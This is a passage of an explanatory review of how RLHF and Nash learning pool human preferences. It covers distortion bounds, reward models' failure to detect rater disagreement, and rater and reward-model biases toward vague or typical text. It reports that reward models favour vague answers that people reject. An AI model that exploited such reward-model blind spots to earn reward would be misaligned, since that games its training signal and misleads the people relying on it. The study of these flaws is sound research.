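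Under this assumption a weak preference produces nearly even votes and a strong one produces nearly unanimous votes, so the pooled data does carry some information about strength of feeling. The effect on the five-rater example is considerable. Divide the utilities by ten, set $\eta$ at 4.6, and collect many votes from raters like these five:

| Borda score | D | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters value D at 10 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
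| Supporters value D at 6 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Both orders now match the ranking by average utility. W no longer causes C to rank above D, because raters who value C at 5 and W at 4 choose C over W only 61% of the time.

This repair works only if hesitation means the same thing for everyone. A rater who always picks the shorter response but doesn't much care would appear to have a strong preference about length. The repair is also incomplete because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the S-shaped curve compresses large differences, so two populations with different average utilities can still produce identical win rates. The pooled votes would reveal differences in average utility exactly only if the curve were a straight line.

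### Distortion: how much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage with distortion, a quantity social choice theorists already used for voting rules. For any population of raters, they consider the ratio of the highest average utility any language model could give them to the average utility of the model a training method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means that the method always delivers at least half the achievable average utility, but no more than about half in the worst case.

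The measure takes average utility as the goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends that goal with Harsanyi's theorem, which gives a weighted sum of users' utilities, and a further requirement that society treat all users alike, which makes the weights equal.

Classical results on distortion assume that voters never hesitate. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that in many such settings the distortion of even the best voting rules grows with the number of candidates. This growth matters much more for a prompt, which has an enormous number of possible responses, than for an election with five candidates. The Borda count does even worse, with infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that the bounds are much better when raters hesitate, because they then depend on $\eta$ and not on the number of responses.

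Some loss remains whatever the method. Suppose that 2.3% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 97.7% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. If $\eta$ is 4.6, the firm votes of the few exactly balance the near-random votes of the many, and every pair of responses splits 50:50. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it. With many responses to choose from, no method can do much better than pick one at random. The general form of this limit is

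$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large.

The proof assumes that each rater judges one pair. If raters judged several, a sophisticated method might detect that the same few people always choose the special response. But RLHF would gain nothing from the extra comparisons because it does not track which votes came from the same person, and Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to RLHF in this case.

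### How Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning from human feedback attains the best possible distortion. It uses a model that predicts what share of raters would prefer one response to another, rather than scoring each response separately. It treats training as a game between two players, each of whom chooses how likely they are to produce each response. Each then draws a response using those probabilities, and the payoff is the margin by which raters prefer one to the other. Nash learning looks for probabilities that no opponent can beat on average.

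For a single prompt, and with nothing holding the model near its starting point, the solution to Nash learning is a maximal lottery, a concept from voting theory. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response is a Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it. In the five-rater example, it picks D with or without W. But if raters always choose the response they value more, it also picks D when D's supporters value it at only 6, which makes D the worst of the three by average utility. In such cases, Nash learning removes the influence of weak extra responses but doesn't recover how strongly people feel.

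The maximal lottery chooses at random when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can represent all three results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The maximal lottery gives each response a one-third chance. If the margins differ, each response's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

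This game has too many possible texts to write out in full, so developers approximate its solution through self-play, training a language model to produce responses that raters would prefer to those of its earlier versions. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Adding exact copies of a response does not change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives the other responses, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

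The guarantee follows from a short argument. Gölz and colleagues enclose the S-shaped curve between straight lines and obtain, for any two responses A and B with average utilities $\bar u_A$ and $\bar u_B$,

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u_A-\ell\,\bar u_B\right), \qquad \ell=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}-\frac12\right)$$

If A wins at least half the votes, the left side is not negative, so $\bar u_A$ is at least $4\ell$ times $\bar u_B$. The same holds for lotteries over responses. The Nash solution wins at least half the votes against any opponent, including the one with the highest average utility, so its average utility is at least $4\ell$ times the best possible. At $\eta=4.6$, $4\ell$ is 43%, which corresponds to a distortion of 2.34 and matches the limit exactly. The result still holds with the penalty for moving away from the starting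 model, provided the Nash solution is compared with other models that stay equally close to the starting model.

A reward model gives a weaker guarantee because it measures each response against the pool of sampled responses rather than against its best rival. If RLHF ends up producing only the response with the highest reward, that response is guaranteed only to do at least as well against the pool as the response with the highest average utility. Converting this guarantee into a bound on average utility requires applying the straight-line bounds twice, which squares the factor. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations that give a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the true worst case for RLHF lies between two known values. The table covers training without the penalty, on pairs of responses drawn independently of each other.

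| $\eta$ | Chance of picking a worthless response over a perfect one | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | between 3.1 and 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | between 8 and 25 |

At $\eta=4.6$, Nash learning always gets at least 43% of the achievable average utility, while the best guarantee for RLHF is somewhere between 18% and 32%. The gap is small when raters are hesitant. As raters become perfectly consistent, both guarantees fall to zero because votes no longer show how much raters care.

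These numbers apply to worst-case populations. They do not predict the loss on an ordinary dataset or imply that Nash learning always gives more average utility than RLHF.

### When the comparisons come from a different model

The most alarming result in Gölz and colleagues' paper concerns RLHF with the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. The construction behind this result has three responses, and it happens to be a case in which a response with a few devoted supporters ranks too high. Here it is with $\eta$ at 4.6 and a minority of 4%:

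| Response | Value to 4% of raters | Value to 96% of raters | Average utility | Votes won against the popular response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | – |
| Mild | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Niche | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

The mild and niche responses both lose heavily to the popular one, but the niche response loses slightly less often because its few supporters strongly prefer it. Raters shown both the mild and niche responses would choose the mild one about 70% of the time. But if 99% of the sampled responses are the popular one, direct comparisons between the other two are so rare that they hardly affect the fit, and the reward model ranks the niche response above the mild one.

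This mistake would be harmless if the language model could learn to write the popular response, which has the highest reward. But if the model almost never writes that response at the start, and writes the other two equally often, the penalty keeps the popular response rare. Training can then only shift the balance between the mild and the niche response, and it shifts it toward the worse one. Average utility ends up near 0.04, when about 0.21 was possible. Nash learning avoids this because it compares the two responses that the model can actually produce.

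In their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model, and is not inherent in RLHF. They analyse a version with reward clipping, which treats rewards outside a set range as if they lay at its edge. They keep the assumption that each rater follows an individual Bradley–Terry model. Their bound depends on $B$, the largest allowed gap between a response's log-probability in the comparison data and its log-probability under the starting model.

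In the "representative" regime, distortion grows in proportion to $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. $B$ is a logarithm, so it rises slowly. A hundredfold difference in how common a response is gives a $B$ of 4.6, and a ten-thousandfold difference gives 9.2, which only doubles the bound. If the comparisons come from the starting model, distortion is at most proportional to $\eta$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

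The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues relied on a large mismatch for their exponential example and left open what happens without one. Oko and colleagues answer that question for clipped rewards. Their result is reassuring for developers who collect votes on samples from the model they are about to train, but less so for those who use a ready-made reward model, as the Rufus-Air recipe does, because the comparisons behind it may well have come from other models.

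The bound in the abstract of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* puts RLHF without a mismatch within a constant factor of the best guarantee that such votes allow, and at $\eta=4.6$ that guarantee is only 43% of the ideal. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's lay summary, which describes RLHF without a mismatch as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The result also doesn't restore the information missing from the votes, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular polarizing response deserves its rank.

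### Losses measured on real ratings

Measured losses can be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. They then calculated average utility directly from the ratings of held-out people. Their simulated raters always chose the coffee with the higher rating and chose at random only to break ties, so the theory gave no guarantee in this case.

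They calculated the ratio for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For the group that fared worst in each run, the best lottery for that group would have given its members on average 1.28 times the utility they got from Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random did better, with a lower ratio of 1.12. Nash learning had raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

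The ranking changed in a second test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue, two of them factually wrong. Nash learning's figure for the worst-served group was 1.36, against 1.74 for choosing at random. Pooling votes helped every persona avoid answers that hardly anyone wanted, whereas there was less agreement to exploit in the coffee test. Brodkey and colleagues did not test a standard reward model, and both tests kept every method fairly close to random choice, which limits how much any group could lose.

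## Do trained reward models notice that people disagree?

Standard reward models mostly don't detect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues found that these models score two responses about as far apart when raters disagree about them as when raters agree. This finding doesn't establish whether reward models rank polarizing responses too low, and no published study appears to have tested that directly on trained models and real text.

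### What raters disagree about

Public datasets often give only one combined label per pair of responses, but Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Most of the prompts came from real chatbot users.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Judgments per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters' task | Pick the better response, or a tie, and say whether the preference is slight or significant | Score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 |
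| Number of raters | 189 | About 1,000 |
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Strongly contested pairs | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement between raters (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

A pair of responses is contested here if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. It is strongly contested if each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. In HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between a rater's two scores is a slight preference, and two points or more is a significant one. Raters in both datasets agreed only modestly, as measured by kappa, which runs from 0 for no agreement beyond chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

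Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because disagreement over a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as headings and lists | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
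| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |

An ambiguous request can make two different responses reasonable. One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In another example, raters disagreed over how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be. One response brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other kept to the general idea.

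The percentages are rough, since three authors who labelled the same pairs agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement (kappa of about 0.6). The paper's main conclusion is that most disagreement comes from differences in taste, not raters' mistakes. Mistakes still explain some disagreements, such as when one rater misses a false statement that another spots.

Few of these causes suggest that anyone hated a response, so the datasets are better for testing whether reward models detect disagreement than how they treat polarizing responses.

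### Do score gaps shrink when raters split?

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual vote. They also tested two much larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref only, because their developers had trained them on HelpSteer2.

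The table covers the Bradley–Terry models. The middle columns show each model's average confidence that the response it scored higher would win. An agreed preference is a pair in which no rater opposed the majority's choice, and an agreed tie is a pair that most raters called a tie.

| Reward model | Test data | Confidence on agreed preferences | Confidence on agreed ties | AUROC for detecting strongly contested pairs |
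|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 0.46 |
| All votes | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 0.49 |
| Majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 0.48 |
| All votes | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 0.49 |

The models were less confident about ties, but they did not respond to disagreement in the same way. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from majority labels, gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a preference and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on strongly contested ones, where raters on both sides had strong preferences. A model that detected disagreement would have had a smaller gap on the strongly contested pairs.

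The last column of the table measures how well a small gap predicts that raters will disagree. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, with equal gaps counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. For example, suppose two contested pairs have gaps of 0.3 and 1.4, and two agreed pairs have gaps of 0.8 and 1.6. The contested pair has the smaller gap in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

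All the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a developer who treated small gaps as a sign of disagreement would do no better than guessing. Size didn't help, since Nemotron, the largest model, scored lowest.

AUROC values below 0.5 are only weak evidence that reward models are more decisive about contested pairs than agreed ones. If the MultiPref test pairs resemble the whole dataset, only about 55 of the 500 are strongly contested, and chance alone would typically move the AUROC by about 0.04 in either direction. Only Nemotron's 0.40 is clearly below 0.5. Any pairs in the comparison group that raters agreed were ties would also lower the AUROC, because their gaps are small.

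An AUROC near 1 is not a realistic target because, with only four votes per pair, luck partly determines which pairs look contested. Suppose half of all pairs would split the wider population 60:40 and the other half 90:10. Four random raters would be unanimous on 16% of the 60:40 pairs and 66% of the 90:10 pairs. A reward model whose gaps matched both splits perfectly would then reach an AUROC of only 0.76.

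A reward model can be right to score one response clearly above another even when raters disagree. If four raters split 3–1, a model that matches the 75% vote share should score the majority's choice 1.1 higher. Zhang and colleagues' result is a problem because the score gaps differ little between contested and agreed pairs.

Training on every vote made the models less confident on both agreed preferences and ties, and the AUROC hardly changed. An improvement might have been expected, since the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward gap matches the vote share. The models apparently learned that raters often disagree, but not which pairs they disagree on. The votes do contain some of that information, because reward models that predict a spread of scores reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.65 after training on the same data.

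The standard models predicted individual raters' choices correctly 64% to 68% of the time, about as often as most of the models that predicted a spread. A developer who checked only this accuracy would not notice the problem.

### When a question has several good answers

Reward models are also worse at predicting the size of a majority when a question has several good answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 150 pairs of responses from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They compared the average estimate with the vote share predicted by a small public reward model from the Open Assistant project.

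| Pairs | Number | Correlation with estimated vote share | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Several valid answers | 106 | 0.57 | 26 |
| Responses that paraphrase each other | 26 | 0.63 | 18 |
| Clearly different responses | 124 | 0.64 | 24 |

A correlation can fall because there is less variation to predict, as would happen if most questions with several valid answers split people almost evenly. But less variation alone would not explain why the average error rose by ten points. A reward model that still strongly favored one response when people were almost evenly split would produce this pattern.

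Unfamiliar data accounts for part of the difference. On the four datasets used to train the reward model, the correlations were closer together, at 0.84 for questions with one correct answer and 0.69 for the rest. The authors also expected paraphrases to cause trouble, but the correlation was about the same for paraphrases as for clearly different responses, and the error was smaller. The vote shares are guesses by three people, so an actual poll might give different results.

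Padmakumar and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)}\right)$$

The margin is 1 when everyone prefers the same response and falls to 0 when votes split evenly, so training pushes the two scores further apart when people agree. The original datasets had too few votes to calculate the margin, so Llama 3 70B generated ten artificial votes for each pair. On questions with several valid answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and the average error fell from 26 to 23 points. Results for questions with one correct answer hardly changed.

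The improvement was modest, and it relied on a language model to imitate how people disagree, which may be a poor substitute for real votes. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) report that prompted language models fail to reproduce the structure of human disagreement, even when they reason step by step.

### Do scores follow average ratings less closely where raters disagree?

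Four raters per pair are too few to show much about how opinion is distributed. For *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper mainly about how similarly language models write, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 25 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 750 responses to 50 open-ended prompts. They then compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models.

Across all 750 responses, the reward models' scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.33 with the average ratings, ranging from 0.08 for Nemotron to 0.46 for a reward model from the Tulu 3 project. Jiang and colleagues expected the correlation to be weaker where raters disagreed, because developers mostly train reward models on examples with more agreement. To test this, they repeated the comparison on the responses with the most disagreement.

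The main measure of disagreement was entropy, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over all five values. The table also shows an alternative measure, the share of raters who did not give the most common rating. For comparison, it includes two other scores for the same responses, the text's predictability averaged over 56 language models and a rating from a language model acting as a judge.

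| Scores compared with average ratings | Measure of disagreement | All 750 | Top 120 | Top 60 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Entropy | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Reward models | Share outside the most common rating | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Predictability of the text | Entropy | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Language model judges | Entropy | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

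The reward models' correlation falls from 0.33 to roughly zero when entropy is the measure, but doesn't fall with the alternative measure. Correlations in the smallest groups are also very noisy. With 30 responses, the margin of error is about ±0.36, and averaging six reward models doesn't reduce it much because all six scored the same responses.

A restricted range could explain much of the fall. If ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is 3, so responses with high entropy tend to have similar averages. A correlation shrinks when there is less variation to explain, even if the scores are just as informative as before. If $r$ is the correlation in the full set and the selected group has $k$ times the full set's spread of average ratings, a standard formula gives the expected correlation in the group:

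$$r'=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

With $r$ at 0.33, halving the spread would reduce the correlation to 0.17, close to the 0.18 observed for the top 60. One half is only an illustration, but another test by Jiang and colleagues shows that the effect can be large. They selected the 40% of responses with the most similar average ratings, regardless of how much raters disagreed about them. When they selected from all prompts together, the correlation for reward models fell to between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the selection method.

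Noise in the averages could explain more of it. The standard error of an average of 25 ratings is a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation, or 0.28 if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. If the true averages in a high-entropy group had a standard deviation of only 0.3, sampling noise would make up nearly half the variance in the measured averages and lower the correlation by about another quarter.

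The results for text predictability also suggest that the selection of responses matters. Predictability scores aren't trained to match human preferences, yet their correlation with the ratings fell faster than the reward models' did. Pooled training alone can't easily explain that, but a narrow range and noisy averages could, because they would affect any kind of score.

Entropy is also a poor way to find polarizing responses because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. The wedding roast, with seven 5s and three 1s, has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The conventional toast, with eight 4s and two 3s, has almost as much, at 0.72 bits. Ratings spread evenly over all five values have 2.32 bits. The high-entropy groups therefore contain responses with scattered ratings, and could easily leave out one that half the raters loved and half hated.

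Jiang and colleagues found a similar decline in direct comparisons, using 500 pairs with 25 votes each. The Tulu model's correlation with raters' preferences fell from 0.40 to 0.17 among the 65% of pairs with the most disagreement, and the newer Skywork model's fell from 0.16 to zero. But average preferences span a narrower range here almost by definition, because they are close to zero when votes are nearly even. The formula for disagreement subtracts the more popular response's share of the votes from one, counting each tie as half a vote for each response. A pair that all 25 raters call a tie therefore gets the highest possible disagreement score, as if the raters had split evenly.

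This study is consistent with reward models being less accurate where people disagree, but doesn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on whether reward models detect disagreement, because they separated ties from divided votes and measured score gaps directly.

### Language models as judges

Developers also ask language models to judge which of two responses is better, mainly to compare chatbots. Zhang and colleagues gave one such judge the instructions from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

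| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often across all the pairs people disagreed on, but just as often on the pairs they disagreed on strongly.

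In contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time, chose the refusal 18% of the time, and called the rest ties.

When both responses refused, the judge favoured refusals that did more than decline. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help beat those that did not by 77% to 12%, and refusals that criticized the user's request or values won by 65% to 25%. Refusals that plainly stated that the model could not comply lost by 71% to 22%.

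On a set of ambiguous prompts, the judge also gave responses that covered several interpretations a higher average score (8.5 out of 10) than clarifying questions (6.9). This is weak evidence against a preference for bland text, because listing several possible answers can also be a form of hedging.

To see whether this affects a real benchmark, Zhang and colleagues looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, which uses a language model to score chatbots' responses to real requests. They used a reward model that predicts how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. They calculated each response's divisiveness by multiplying the predicted chance of a 1 by the predicted chance of a 5, which measures polarization better than entropy does. For each prompt, they averaged this score over responses from five leading chatbots, then read the 50 most divisive prompts.

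In 21 of the 50 prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. A chatbot asked for clarification in six of those, and its response lost in five of the six. In another example, a user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for its value. GPT-4 Turbo explained that it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the integral, and it scored 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which thanked the user for the image and went ahead, scored 8.

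A benchmark like this can penalize a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse whenever some users would want it to. But the judge's preferences are not a general bias towards inoffensive responses, since complying with a contested request is often more likely to offend someone than refusing. The WildBench samples are small, and none of these results shows how a reward model trained on human votes would score the same responses.

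### The missing test

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested whether reward models systematically mark down polarizing responses. A test could compare two responses to the same prompt that have the same average rating but divide raters to different degrees. If reward models mark down polarizing responses, the more divisive one should score lower. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which is the same whichever one scores higher. Jiang and colleagues measured how closely scores follow average ratings, and that match could weaken because reward models underrate divisive responses, overrate them, or do some of each.

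Jiang and colleagues' 25 ratings per response could help settle the question. For response $j$ to prompt $i$, let $m_{ij}$ be the average rating and $s_{ij}$ the standard deviation of the ratings. A researcher could fit the equation

$$\text{reward}_{ij}=a_i+f(m_{ij})+c\,s_{ij}+\text{controls}+\text{error}$$

separately for each reward model. The term $a_i$ ensures that responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, and $f$ is a flexible curve for the effect of the average rating. The result of interest is $c$. A negative value would mean that reward falls as ratings spread out around the same average, and a positive one would mean that it rises.

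The curve has to be flexible because the average rating limits how much the ratings can vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{(5-m)(m-1)}$, where $m$ is the average. This is 2 for an average of 3 but only 1.3 for an average of 4.5. Divisive responses are therefore rare among those with the highest averages, and a poorly fitted curve could make an effect of quality look like an effect of disagreement.

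Several other things could distort the result:

- Strict and lenient raters create spread even when they rank responses the same way. Subtracting each rater's own average would remove much of this, and raters in the study judged 15 responses per session, which is enough for a rough estimate.
- Length is the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, and it can also affect reward directly. The controls should include length and formatting.
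- Averages of 25 ratings are imprecise. If poor responses also draw more varied ratings, some of the effect of low quality would show up in $c$. Calculating the average separately from two random halves of the ratings would show how large this error is and allow a correction.

With 750 responses, the test could probably detect a partial correlation of about 0.1 between spread and reward. HelpSteer2 could provide a larger check, but a less precise one because each response has only a few ratings.

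A negative $c$ would still not prove that pooling votes caused the penalty. A researcher could estimate each response's Borda score by comparing its ratings with those of the other 14 responses to the same prompt, then add that score to the equation. If the penalty disappeared, pooling would be a plausible explanation. If it remained, the reward model might be responding to something else that divisive responses share, such as unusual wording. Controlling for the text's predictability would help test this.

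The biggest problem may be a shortage of polarizing responses. Jiang and colleagues' prompts include requests for a metaphor about time, a motto for a social media page and a description of iPhone cases, and few people are likely to hate a reasonable answer to any of these. Researchers could quickly check the standard deviations to see how many of the 750 responses received many 1s and many 5s. If only a few did, researchers would need to collect new ratings on material that divides people, such as political arguments, dark humour or wedding roasts.

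## Do raters and reward models prefer bland text for its own sake?

Language models could become bland even if raters never disagreed. If every rater slightly preferred the vaguer, more familiar or more neutral of two responses, the reward model would learn that preference however developers combined the ratings. A reward model could also learn a preference that its raters don't share, by scoring responses on a feature that often accompanies quality rather than on quality itself.

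The evidence varies with the kind of blandness. Reward models tolerate vagueness that people reject, people seem to slightly prefer familiar wording, and Americans of both parties rate neutral political answers above slanted ones. But raters and reward models also favour some traits that aren't bland, including flattery and a confident tone.

### Vague answers to research questions

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. To test vagueness, they had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without much detail on any. GPT-4o then rewrote the vague version to make it concrete again, at about the same length. The researchers tested the reward models on the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed the effect of vagueness with any side effects of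 rewriting.

The test's 100 questions were about research on language technology. One was how researchers had studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer described what changed when the field adopted models such as BERT. The vague one was a series of headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", with a general phrase under each.

Four public reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the pairs. The table compares the results for all five features in the study. The human figure for vagueness is a range calculated from the average gaps the paper reports between models and people.

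| Feature added to the response | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Between 12% and 31% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% |

The models therefore rated vague responses higher 30 to 50 percentage points more often than people did. But with only about 100 pairs, 61% is barely distinguishable from an even split. The results are stronger evidence that reward models fail to penalize vagueness than that they reward it.

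The human judgments in this comparison are also weak evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited outside raters for the other four features but judged vagueness themselves, because the questions required expertise. They knew the study's topic and had picked scientific questions because vagueness is clearly a flaw in answers to them. Someone who wanted a quick overview might have chosen differently. Structure may also have affected the comparison, since the vague answer in the example had headings and the specific one was in prose.

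Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, the reward model would learn that vague statements are penalized less. The model could also exaggerate weak patterns in its training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had any. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

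Retraining can at least partly correct the fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on 1,000 extra pairs in which a vague response was ranked below the one that raters had originally chosen. The models then picked the vague response about 31% of the time, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

### Familiar wording at equal correctness

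Typicality bias is the alleged tendency of raters to favour familiar text over less familiar text of the same quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, base the idea on psychological research. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied contested pairs.) People tend to like things they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better written. The paper represents the bias as an extra term in the reward for a response $y$:

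$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that a base model assigns to the response. A base model is a language model trained to predict text, without any preference training. It gives typical text a high probability, so a positive $\alpha$ means that typical responses earn extra reward.

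To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. They then used logistic regression to test whether the more typical response in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one).

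The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a 59% to 60% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49 when the regression used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

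The regression controlled for correctness but no other aspect of quality. A typical response may also be clearer, better organized or closer to what the user asked, and raters would be right to reward that. Length is another possible confounder, because later words in a long response are often easier to predict from earlier ones. The study therefore supports the claim that raters prefer typical text when correctness is equal, but not the stronger claim that they prefer it when quality is equal.

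Results from other datasets have the same limitation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked four more datasets and found that the preferred response was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. Those checks did not control even for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset. On Jiang and colleagues' open-ended prompts, where correctness matters less, average ratings also rose with the predictability of the text.

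If the bias is real, training amplifies it. Adding the typicality term to the idealized solution from earlier, with $\beta$ again the strength of optimization and the base model as the starting point, gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)},\qquad \gamma=1+\alpha\beta$$

Suppose a conventional toast and an unusual one are equally good, and the base model writes the conventional one twice as often. Training raises the ratio from 2:1 to 4:1 if $\gamma$ is 2, and to 16:1 if $\gamma$ is 4. Since the toasts are equally good, this shift comes from typicality, and it can happen even when raters agree completely.

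However, the estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is about 0.006, so $\gamma$ would be only 1.03 at $\beta=5$. Whole responses can differ greatly in probability, so even a small increase in the exponent has some effect. But the measured bias alone doesn't imply the near-total collapse onto one response that the formula allows.

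Collecting more votes would not remove the bias toward typical text, because the bias lies in the judgments themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. Typical text can also be offensive. For example, a stock joke about mothers-in-law is highly typical, but it would offend some wedding guests.

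### Neutral answers to political questions

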